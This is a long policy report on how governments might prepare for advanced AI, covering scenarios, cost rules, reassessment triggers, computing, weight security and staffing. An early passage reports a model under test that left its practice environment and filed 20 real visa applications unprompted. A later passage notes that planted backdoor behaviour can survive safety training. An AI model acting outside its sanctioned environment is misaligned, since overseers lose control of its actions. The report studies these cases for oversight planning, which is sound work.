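- a slower shift in the balance of power as militaries adopt AI at scale
- a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making dangerous weapons
- AI systems that act with enough autonomy to count as independent actors
- instability caused by the race itself, if states fear losing it

Only the wonder weapon clearly depends on fast progress. Militaries could alter the balance of power even if models stopped improving, because many militaries have barely begun to use the models they have. Companies were already adding safeguards against weapons advice in 2025. A government that believes its rival is about to reach AGI may act on that belief and cause instability, even if progress has stalled.

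Models can also act autonomously before AGI arrives. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The harm was trivial, but the model acted outside its test without being asked to.

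So four of the five problems belong in every scenario, including the stalled one, which is a strong reason not to make defensive work depend on a forecast of AGI. The test also shows a gap in the scenarios: all four cover how fast AI improves, but not who is ahead. Planners should run the continued and accelerating scenarios twice, once with an American company in the lead and once with a Chinese one.

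### When a preparation is worth its cost

Scenarios without probabilities have a weakness of their own, because an agency could spend its whole budget on a vivid but remote danger. A simple rule brings the probabilities back. A preparation is worth buying if

p × L × s > C

Here p is the probability of the loss, L is its size, s is the share of the loss that preparing would avoid, and C is the cost of preparing. In an invented example, preparing costs 2, the loss would be 100, and preparing would avoid 0.3 of it. The break-even probability is 2 / (100 × 0.3), or 6.7 percent.

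An agency can use the rule to tell which disagreements it has to settle. Suppose the loss has a one-in-five chance of occurring if AGI arrives by 2030 and no chance otherwise. An analyst who gives AGI by 2030 a 60 percent chance gets a p of 12 percent, and one who gives it a 40 percent chance gets 8 percent. Both figures are above the 6.7 percent threshold, so both analysts would buy the preparation and the agency does not have to settle their disagreement. It does have to settle their disagreement with a colleague who gives AGI by 2030 a 10 percent chance, because that colleague gets a p of 2 percent and would not buy the preparation.

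Someone can easily abuse the rule by inflating the loss. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 lowers the break-even probability to 0.067 percent, which almost any danger exceeds. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to catastrophe can justify nearly any precautionary spending, while the harms of excessive precaution are easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the research that precautions prevent.

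The best reply is to begin with robust investments, which are worth making in every plausible AI future. Suppose the preparation that costs 2 also brings 1.5 in everyday benefits, perhaps because the staff who test models for dangerous abilities also stop the agency from buying bad software. Its net cost is then 0.5, and the break-even probability falls to 1.7 percent. If the everyday benefits reach 2, the agency should buy it however likely AGI seems and however large the potential loss.

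Overestimating the loss, L, also matters less when an agency compares several preparations against the same danger. L is the same for all of them, so the agency can rank them by s/C, the share of the loss avoided per unit of cost. An inflated L can still make the total budget too big, but it doesn't change the ranking.

Sarma and colleagues count four things as robust: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, the tracking of capability trends, and forums for international coordination. The details are in the sections "Providing the computing, facilities and money", "Finding and keeping the staff" and "Testing, buying, deploying and updating models".

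### Lead times and doublings

An agency can make the correct decision and still make it too late. The table shows how much time horizons would grow while an agency waits for something it has already decided to acquire.

| Lead time | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days, a White House review | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Two years, a budget cycle | 64-fold | 13-fold |
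| Three years, the least time for new gas or solar power | 512-fold | 48-fold |

A 64-fold longer horizon means that an agency that specifies a model at the start of a budget cycle will probably receive an obsolete one, even though the longer horizon does not make a model 64 times as useful. Budgets should therefore fund the capacity to run and test whichever models are best at the time, and agencies should choose the model as late as possible.

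An agency can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start. Suppose it wants a defense in place by the time models can do 160-hour software projects, and the defense takes a year to acquire. If horizons double every four months, they will double three times in that year, so the agency needs to start when the horizon is 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, so that point has probably passed.

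Work on a defense that takes two years would have had to start when models reached a horizon of 2.5 hours, which they did in 2025. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, work would have had to start at about 12 hours, the estimated horizon for February 2026. If an agency waits for proof of a capability before ordering a slow defense against it, it will lack that defense for a year or two.

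Acting early is wasteful, though, when the lead time is short. An agency that can buy a software subscription in a month has no reason to commit to one for three years. Long lead times justify early decisions mainly for things that would be useful in all four scenarios, such as electrical capacity and secure buildings.

### Triggers for changing the plan

A plan based on scenarios needs a way to tell which one is happening. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessment triggers tied to observable events, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either event would undermine plans that assume slow progress. They also warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts argue about what it means when a system crosses one, and the right response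 depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires officials to make a decision but leaves the choice to them. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a reason for modesty about thresholds. It is also a reason to make an official responsible for each threshold, because no official had to do anything when AI reached those milestones.

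The US government might start with this set. The first two rows adapt the RAND examples. The other thresholds and all of the owners are suggestions.

| Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects that agents finish alone | Half of a private set of four-week projects | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Review cyber defenses within 30 days |
| Share of AI research that AI automates | 50 percent at any leading company | White House AI lead | Replace quarterly reviews with monthly ones |
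| Lag of the best Chinese model | Under three months, in two successive quarters | Director of National Intelligence | Reconsider plans that rely on an American lead |
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | A rise of less than 7 points in a year, half the recent pace | Each agency's budget office | Review purchases that pay off only if progress continues |
| Unauthorized action by an AI system on a government network | One confirmed case | Pentagon research chief | Suspend the system's access and hold a joint review within 72 hours |

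The visa applications would have set off the last trigger. Only that trigger leads to immediate action, because cutting off one system takes little time or effort and is easy to reverse. The others lead only to reviews, where a false alarm wastes only staff time, so their thresholds can be fairly low. Requiring two readings in a row keeps a noisy measurement from setting off those triggers too often.

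Planners can easily forget to include a trigger for scaling back if progress is slow. Without it, a plan can only grow, and officials who predicted rapid gains never have to return the money. But slow progress should not cancel defensive work, since most of the problems Mitre identifies would remain even if models stopped improving.

How often to check depends on the scenario. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several imperfect indicators in real time. If horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold between annual reviews.

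### Four strategies compared

Current American policy concentrates on frontier models. According to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the June memorandum calls for agencies to deepen partnerships with AI companies and guard frontier models and the data centers that run them. The alternative, which follows from Jack Corrigan's warning about lock-in, is to invest in several kinds of AI.

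Others want the government to build AGI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) reject an all-out race and borrow from the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their "AGI Rideout" would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep future leaders' options open, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

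| Strategy | If progress stalls or slows | If it continues | If it accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on frontier models | Agencies overpay for abilities that soon become cheap | Staff get the best tools but depend on a few companies | Agencies get early access but may not be able to control what they deploy |
| Spread bets | The country has a head start on the next method | Most of the alternatives lag behind | New methods may arrive too late, unless AI helps develop them |
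| National AGI project | The government has spent hundreds of billions of dollars for little | The project duplicates private work | It could bring a decisive lead or provoke a conflict |
| AGI Rideout | Stronger defenses are still useful | Defenses limit the harm from rivals' new abilities | It fails if defenses cannot keep up |

A national project does well in only one column, and only if being first brings a lasting advantage. It would also draw on the same limited chip supply as private companies, so at first it would mostly move computing power from one American developer to another. The hardware for a single leading run in 2030 could cost $380 billion to $600 billion. A project on that scale would be hard to hide and could cause the instability that Mitre described.

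Supporters can reply that Rideout assumes away the worst case, in which the first country to reach AGI could disable everyone else's defenses and resilience would not be enough. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on AI, leans towards this view. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Present evidence can't settle whether the first country's advantage would be decisive. A lag of seven months suggests that the advantage would be brief at today's pace, but it might be decisive if progress accelerated sharply.

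These strategies can be combined, however, and their costs differ enormously. An agency can both give its staff frontier models and spend on resilience, since each helps in most scenarios. A modest research budget is enough to follow the alternatives to large models. The government could keep a written contingency plan for a national project, linked to the trigger on automated research, for the cost of a few planners' salaries.

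### What the planning exercises found

RAND has used its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players act as the president's senior security advisers, to test how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asked for direct government support.

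The players first had trouble deciding whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself what the technology could do and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to accept steps that might destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

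Players often proposed capital investment and looser energy rules to help the company, and some considered giving AI developers access to classified data. The more aggressive responses would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An agency that expects to need such shortcuts should settle their legal basis, and who has the authority to approve them, before a crisis.

A later set of seven games, covered in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare", dealt with unrest at home. In the scenario, China exploited Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. They expected state and local officials to face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. They also thought the propaganda worked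 because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing.

Mitre's list contains nothing quite like this danger, which does not depend on AGI. It could arise in the stalled scenario if existing models put enough people out of work. Planners should add it to all four scenarios.

Games like these are weak evidence of what would really happen. Each societal warfare session lasted two hours, and the players included law students and RAND researchers as well as former officials. The games are more useful for finding missing phone numbers, legal powers and technical advice. An agency can find its own gaps by running a game with the people who would respond to a real crisis.

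### Who owns the plan in Washington

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named for his preferred term for AI. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is one of three vice chairs, and the members include the vice president and the defense secretary. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The report is due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, or about eleven days later if they began with the first formal meeting in mid-October.

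The Force has already begun to deal with incidents. After the visa applications came to light, it said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that at its first meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for this. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The charter also includes the question of whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. For now, officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing risk. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* notes that Trump has rejected calls for new regulation and prioritized staying ahead of China.

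Other departments are setting up counterparts. On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The task force will also be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

Congress separately directed the Pentagon, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The committee must study where frontier models and other possible routes to AGI are heading, assess what adversaries are doing, and develop a strategy for adopting and controlling such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

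The two reports should therefore arrive within about two weeks of each other, one for the president and one for Congress. If they define AGI differently or assume different rates of progress, agencies could receive conflicting instructions. Michael and Hegseth connect the Pentagon to the Force, so they are well placed to insist on one set of definitions and scenarios for both.

Neither body is permanent. The steering committee expires at the end of 2027. The White House can extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its work to an agency, but Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complains that it lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. A two-year budget approved in early 2027 would last longer than the committee and quite possibly the Force. Any trigger assigned to either body must also be assigned to a permanent office with the staff and legal authority to call the review.

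## Providing the computing, facilities and money

A security agency needs somewhere to run AI models in every scenario, including the stalled one. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for defense, mainly because of missing computing infrastructure and slow procurement. How much computing an agency should buy depends on the job, and most jobs need far less than a frontier developer's data center provides.

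### What an agency needs computing for

The largest everyday need is running models on classified data. A model with a trillion parameters fills about a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes one byte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one working copy fits on 13 chips. Two eight-chip servers would hold it with some room left for users' documents. The agency adds copies as more people use the model.

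Testing new models takes similar hardware for shorter periods, but the hardware must be isolated. Generous and colleagues want an air-gapped machine, one with no connection to any outside network, for studying how a rogue AI would behave. A few servers would be enough for most tests.

They also propose a much larger project, an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where huge numbers of agents would search for military breakthroughs that an adversary might find first. They say that for a few hundred dollars, AI can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, which could break codes. That looks optimistic, because at $5 per million tokens, $300 split among a thousand algorithms buys 60,000 tokens for each, which is enough to write a short program but not to test it seriously. The argument still works for problems where checking an answer takes little computing.

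Adapting a model to an agency's own documents takes little computing. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilization would finish in about 18 hours. Reinforcement learning on the agency's own tasks could take much more computing, because the model has to attempt each task many times.

Keeping service running in a crisis depends more on where the computing is and who controls it than on how much there is. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that government data could go to foreign clouds. An agency that relies on AI needs a second site with a copy of the weights, and a smaller model that can run locally if both sites fail. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), suggests measuring "Compute Mobilization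 Latency", which is how long it takes to get computing capacity running after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. An agency could measure its own latency in a drill.

None of this work requires frontier-scale hardware, which is needed only to train a frontier model. An agency that can buy or download such a model does not need to train its own.

### A demand estimate

Suppose 10,000 analysts each use 2 million tokens a day. That is about 1.5 million words, so most of it must be documents that the model reads for them. At an average of $5 per million tokens, the bill is:

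10,000 × 2 × $5 = $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year

Suppose each analyst hands the work to agents that each use 2 million tokens a day, which is close to the rate in the benchmark runs that Chan and colleagues cite.

| | No agents | Five agents each | Fifty agents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 20 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Cost a year | $36.5 million | $183 million | $1.8 billion |
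| H100s needed | 1,400 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| Power, with cooling | 2.4 MW | 3.9 MW | 39 MW |
| Cost to build | $75 million | $125 million | $1.25 billion |

The hardware rows are based on a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Utilization is set at 10 percent because running a model usually keeps chips less busy than training one. At that rate, an H100 handles about 43 million tokens a day. Building costs are based on Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at about $32 million per megawatt, and a small classified site would cost more per megawatt. At 30 percent utilization, the figures in the last three rows would be a third as large.

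Five agents per analyst use five times the tokens but need only 1.7 times the chips, because agents can run all night. Analysts all work during the same eight hours, so the agency has to buy enough chips for that peak. The 1,400 chips in the first column could run two agents per analyst overnight for little more than the cost of electricity.

If each person at the agency had fifty agents, the agency would use a tenth of the tokens that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could generate. Its bill would be nearly as large as the Department of Energy's whole AI budget request for fiscal year 2027.

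At these prices, owning hardware looks cheaper than paying by the token. The equipment and building would pay for themselves in about two years without agents and in about eight months with fifty agents each, not counting staff, electricity and security. But the token price also covers the developer's cost of creating the model, and an agency with its own chips still has to license a closed model or use an open-weight one.

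At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, prices fall fivefold a year. That would cut the $1.8 billion bill to $73 million after two years, but only if analysts were still content with today's capabilities.

### Five ways to get the computing

| Option | Cost | Lead time | Security | Dependence on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Pay for use | Weeks, once approved | Unclassified work only | High |
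| Classified cloud | Higher prices, often with a minimum commitment | Months if capacity exists, years if not | Isolated networks, up to top secret | High, with few vendors |
| Government-owned cluster | Large sum at the start, cheap if busy | About a year in an existing building, several years in a new one | Agency controls access | Low for operation, but it still needs chips and models |
| Reserved space in a private data center | Fixed rent, used or not | Months to years | Depends on physical separation | Medium to high |
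| Open-weight models on local machines | Low for small groups | Weeks to months | Can run with no outside connection | Low |

Classified cloud has the broadest use, but new models reach it late. Microsoft spent about 18 months preparing an isolated top-secret cloud for GPT-4 and switched it on in May 2024, when the model was more than a year old. At the recent pace of progress, a similar delay would leave analysts with a very outdated tool.

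Closed models can sometimes run outside the developer's cloud. OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the laboratory moved to a classified network in 2025. The laboratory controls the machine but still depends on OpenAI for the next model.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for open-weight models. Any qualified company can adapt and repair an open-weight model, so an agency can have companies compete to maintain it. CSIS compares this with the Army's purchase of a new assault aircraft. The Army rejected a bid $3.6 billion lower than the winner's because it did not fully meet the requirements for an open design, and chose a company that offered all the technical data needed for maintenance. A developer of closed models is unlikely to give a rival the weights needed to repair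 its model.

CSIS also argues that public weights make it easier for outsiders to find flaws. This is true of some flaws, but nobody can reliably find a hidden instruction by inspecting a model's billions of weights. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could keep a planted behavior through ordinary safety training. This risk matters because some of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An agency that runs a Chinese model should keep it off outside networks and check any code it writes.

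Combining their own cluster with classified cloud makes sense for most agencies. The cluster can handle testing, sensitive work and a minimum service in a crisis, while the cloud provides the newest closed models and extra capacity when demand peaks. Running an open-weight model on the cluster also gives the agency a fallback if a supplier raises prices or withdraws.

### What the United States is building

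The Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for up to $9 billion of work at all classification levels. The CIA reached a similar agreement with five companies in 2020. In November 2025 Amazon promised to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of computing for government customers, including in its secret and top-secret cloud regions. That much computing would support more than thirty agencies with fifty AI agents per analyst.

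The largest public program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists security projects such as tracing nuclear material to its source, detecting biological threats and speeding up the design of weapon components. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission had started 297 projects by November 2026 and secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners.

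The program also gives researchers a shared platform, the American Science Cloud. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* says the first round of funding opens it to 342 organizations. Such broad access suits open science, but an intelligence agency would need a separate, classified version.

The headline of $5 billion says little about how much new computing the government has bought. The commitments come from more than 15 agencies and include research awards and funding opportunities. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the early money came from the Energy Department's regular budget. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives a clearer picture of federal spending on AI there:

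| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | None | None | $1,200 million |
| Nuclear security agency | $176 million | $283 million | $225 million |
| All AI and machine learning | $769 million | $889 million | $1,969 million |

The whole increase comes from the new office, which would pay for several AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission. AI spending in the rest of the department would fall by $120 million, and the nuclear security agency's share would drop by a fifth. The Department of Energy also asked for $1.1 billion less for its Office of Science. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Zhang that his office is not diverting research funds to the mission. The budget figures don't prove him wrong, since the cuts and the increase could have separate causes, but they show that a security agency should not assume its own AI budget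 will rise because of a large national AI program.

Some of the partners' contributions also have limits. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft is giving $60 million, including $40 million in credits for its own cloud and AI services over three years. At about $13 million a year, the credits would cover the 10,000 analysts without agents for a little over four months. When the credits run out, researchers will have to pay or move their work elsewhere.

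The planned machines are large by an agency's standards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two at Argonne National Laboratory. Equinox, due in 2026, is to have 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice is to have 100,000. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so Equinox could roughly meet the demand from fifty agents per analyst. Solstice would have about a fifth of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

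### Data centers on federal land

A data center on government land may be privately run and serve commercial customers. The investment firm Brookfield will use private money to develop and operate a $100 billion site at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that Brookfield was still discussing the space with commercial partners. The announced terms do not set aside any capacity for security agencies.

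These sites also take a long time to develop. The Energy Department listed 16 possible locations in April 2025. That September, it asked for proposals for one of them, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that by July 2026 the department had only chosen a company to negotiate with. The lease, permits and security reviews were still to come. WTOP News gives a completion date of 2031 for the Paducah project, while Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* quotes the partners as saying 2032. The department's largest project, in Ohio, would power a 10 GW data center mostly with new gas plants.

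The government can bargain with developers because they want land that already has transmission lines, water and roads. In return, it could ask for a physically separate hall with its own power and an option to take over more space in an emergency. One percent of Paducah's 1.2 GW of computing would be 12 MW, enough to run about 15 agents for each of the 10,000 analysts.

*Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, proposed instead that the government put a world-class cluster on a military base near the capital, where permits would be quicker to get. That would speed up construction but would not shorten the wait for power and chips.

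### Britain, Europe and states without a frontier developer

Isambard-AI, a publicly funded research computer in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 chips roughly equal to H100s, about four times as many as the 10,000 analysts need without agents. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. For secret work, the Ministry of Defence relies on an American supplier, under a £400 million contract for an isolated Google cloud in Britain.

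The European Union pools its members' money. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's, so it could serve fifty agents per analyst if scientists were not using it. In 2025 the European Commission also proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Shared machines suit research and model testing but are harder to use for national secrets, because 27 governments would have to agree on who may enter the building and who gets priority in a crisis.

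Even a small state with no frontier developer could run an open-weight model itself. An intelligence service with 1,000 analysts and no AI agents would need about 140 H100s, or 18 servers, costing around $7.5 million, which almost any government could afford. The best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier in late 2025, so the state would not lose much capability by using one.

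Training a national model is a weaker choice. In September 2025, Switzerland released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Apertus is not a frontier model, though the project gave Swiss researchers experience and a fully documented model.

Foreign clouds can supply frontier models, but another government can interrupt access, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. A small state should therefore keep its minimum service on its own machines and rent the rest, preferably from suppliers in two countries. It can also protect its data by keeping copies abroad. Estonia stores copies of vital government records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission.

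### Power and buildings

Serving the 10,000 analysts without agents takes 2.4 MW, which a large office site can often get from the local grid. Giving each analyst fifty agents takes 39 MW, which would probably require a new substation and years of negotiation with the utility. Either setup needs backup generators, since a crisis that makes the service urgent may also cut the power.

Existing secure rooms may be of little use for housing new AI chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while many older server rooms were built for 10 kilowatts per rack or less. A classified site also needs cleared guards and maintenance workers, controlled entry, and shielding so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the equipment. Retrofitting a building to meet these requirements is slow, so agencies should survey their buildings before they order chips.

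### Protecting model weights

In 2024 a RAND team led by Sella Nevo proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
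| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

For SL5, the RAND team recommended completely isolated networks for work on the weights, special hardware that lets people use a model without reading its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave. Such a limit works because the weights are much larger than the answers. If a tenth of the analysts' 20 billion daily tokens are answers that leave the secure area, they total 8 gigabytes a day at four bytes per token. With the connection limited to that amount, an intruder using all of it would need 125 days to remove a one-terabyte model.

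Heavy use of agents weakens this protection. With fifty agents per analyst, the same share of answers comes to 400 gigabytes a day, and a connection with that capacity could leak the model in two and a half days. The agency can avoid the problem by keeping the agents inside the secure area and letting out only their finished reports.

RAND concluded that no one could reach SL5 at the time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Commercial sites still appear to be well short of SL5. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who specifically targeted the company.

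Government classified networks already have much of the isolation that SL5 requires. But trusted employees have repeatedly carried secrets out of them, and isolation does not protect against a chip that someone tampered with before delivery. An agency does not need SL5 for every model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the agency need not guard the original weights, but it must protect the prompts and any version trained on secret documents. A closed frontier model needs the strongest protection available, and its developer may refuse to install it without that.

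### Budgets that fix spending years ahead

The Pentagon starts preparing a budget about two years before it can spend the money. Congress limits what each kind of money can buy and how long it remains available. Operating funds, which usually pay for cloud subscriptions, generally last one year. Research funds last two, equipment funds three, and construction funds five. An agency that planned to buy a cluster can't simply use the money for cloud services when a better offer appears. If Congress misses its deadline and extends the previous year's budget, the agency usually can't start new projects.

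AI agents create the opposite problem, because their costs can rise within days. An agency with $36.5 million for the year would spend it in about a week if every analyst started fifty agents. US law forbids agencies from spending more than Congress has provided, so managers need automatic limits for each office and a reserve for emergencies.

The simplest remedy is to ask Congress to fund computing capacity as a single purpose and let the agency decide during the year how much to rent and how much to own. The Pentagon has tested a similar idea for software since 2021, with one budget category that covers development, purchase and operation. Lawmakers may object that a broad category is harder to oversee, but quarterly reports on tokens used, the price paid and the share of chips idle would address much of that concern.

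Leasing also limits the loss if the method changes, though it costs more than buying if the machine stays useful after the lease ends. The Department of Energy, for example, asked for $6 million in fiscal 2027 to continue a four-year lease on Joule 3, a supercomputer at one of its laboratories.

### What the investment is worth if progress stalls

Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could invest too much in the wrong path and fall behind countries that chose better. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from a company that gains when governments buy more computing.

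How much an agency would lose depends on what it has bought. Brookfield expects about 30 percent of the money at Paducah to go to construction and power, and the rest to equipment such as chips and servers. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, but chips lose most of their value within several years, whether or not models improve.

Suppose an agency expects fifty agents per analyst, but models stall and its analysts find work for only five. If it had built everything at once for $1.25 billion, it would use only $125 million worth and leave $1.125 billion idle. If it had built the power supply and halls in full but bought chips for only five agents per analyst, it would have spent about $460 million, with about $340 million idle. The risk of waiting to buy the remaining chips is that they may be scarce or expensive if demand does arrive.

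The agency could reuse much of what it had already built. It could lease spare halls to other agencies. Its language-model chips could also run image analysis and many scientific programs, but they would be less useful for nuclear weapons simulation, which needs very precise arithmetic that some newer AI chips do slowly. Secure rooms, backup power and a tested second site would keep nearly all their value.

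If progress stalled, long commitments at fixed prices would be the worst purchases. The price of the best available model would fall, so an agency locked into today's price for five years would overpay for most of that time. Custom hardware that runs only one company's models would also be hard to reuse. But the chips already in place would stay useful longer than usual, because no better model would require new ones.

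## Finding and keeping the staff

An agency with good computers still needs people who can judge what its models can do. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, warns that a handful of companies hold most of the expertise in advanced AI. An agency can't match those companies' staff, but it can do a lot with a few people in the right jobs.

### Six jobs and how to check competence

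| Job | What the person must be able to do | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Test builder | Design and run tests, and tell a weak model from a faulty test | Find the fault in a broken test |
| Threat specialist (cyber, biological or nuclear) | Judge whether a model's answer would really help an attacker | Grade a mix of sound and subtly wrong answers |
| Secure-systems engineer | Keep models running on isolated networks | Restore a failed service in a timed drill |
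| Buyer | See what a model contract prevents the agency from doing | Mark up a contract that omits the right to test updates |
| Forecaster | Give probabilities for dated events and revise them | Compare past forecasts with what happened |
| Ordinary user | Know when to check the model's work | Find errors planted in a model's output |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, splits the first job between two roles. According to its 2026 advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, while research engineers build the systems that run them. Applicants may face a research interview and a technical assessment. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert describes a take-home exercise, which the candidate then discusses with a serving manager. An agency with no experts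 of its own would have to borrow some to mark exercises like these.

Handling emergencies takes more than technical skill. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI-related threats, and more investment in threat modeling and forecasting skills.

### Government and company pay

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

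| | CAISI | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff | About 4,000 in late 2025 |
| Public funding | $15 million in fiscal 2026 | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Not applicable |
| Pay | Up to about $195,000 on the ordinary federal scale | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) | Stock awards averaging about $1.5 million |

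Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says Britain's AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the funding ratio at about eight, apparently because it leaves out a temporary loan that supplements CAISI's regular $10 million. The gap may widen, since the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks the center will need closer to $100 million.

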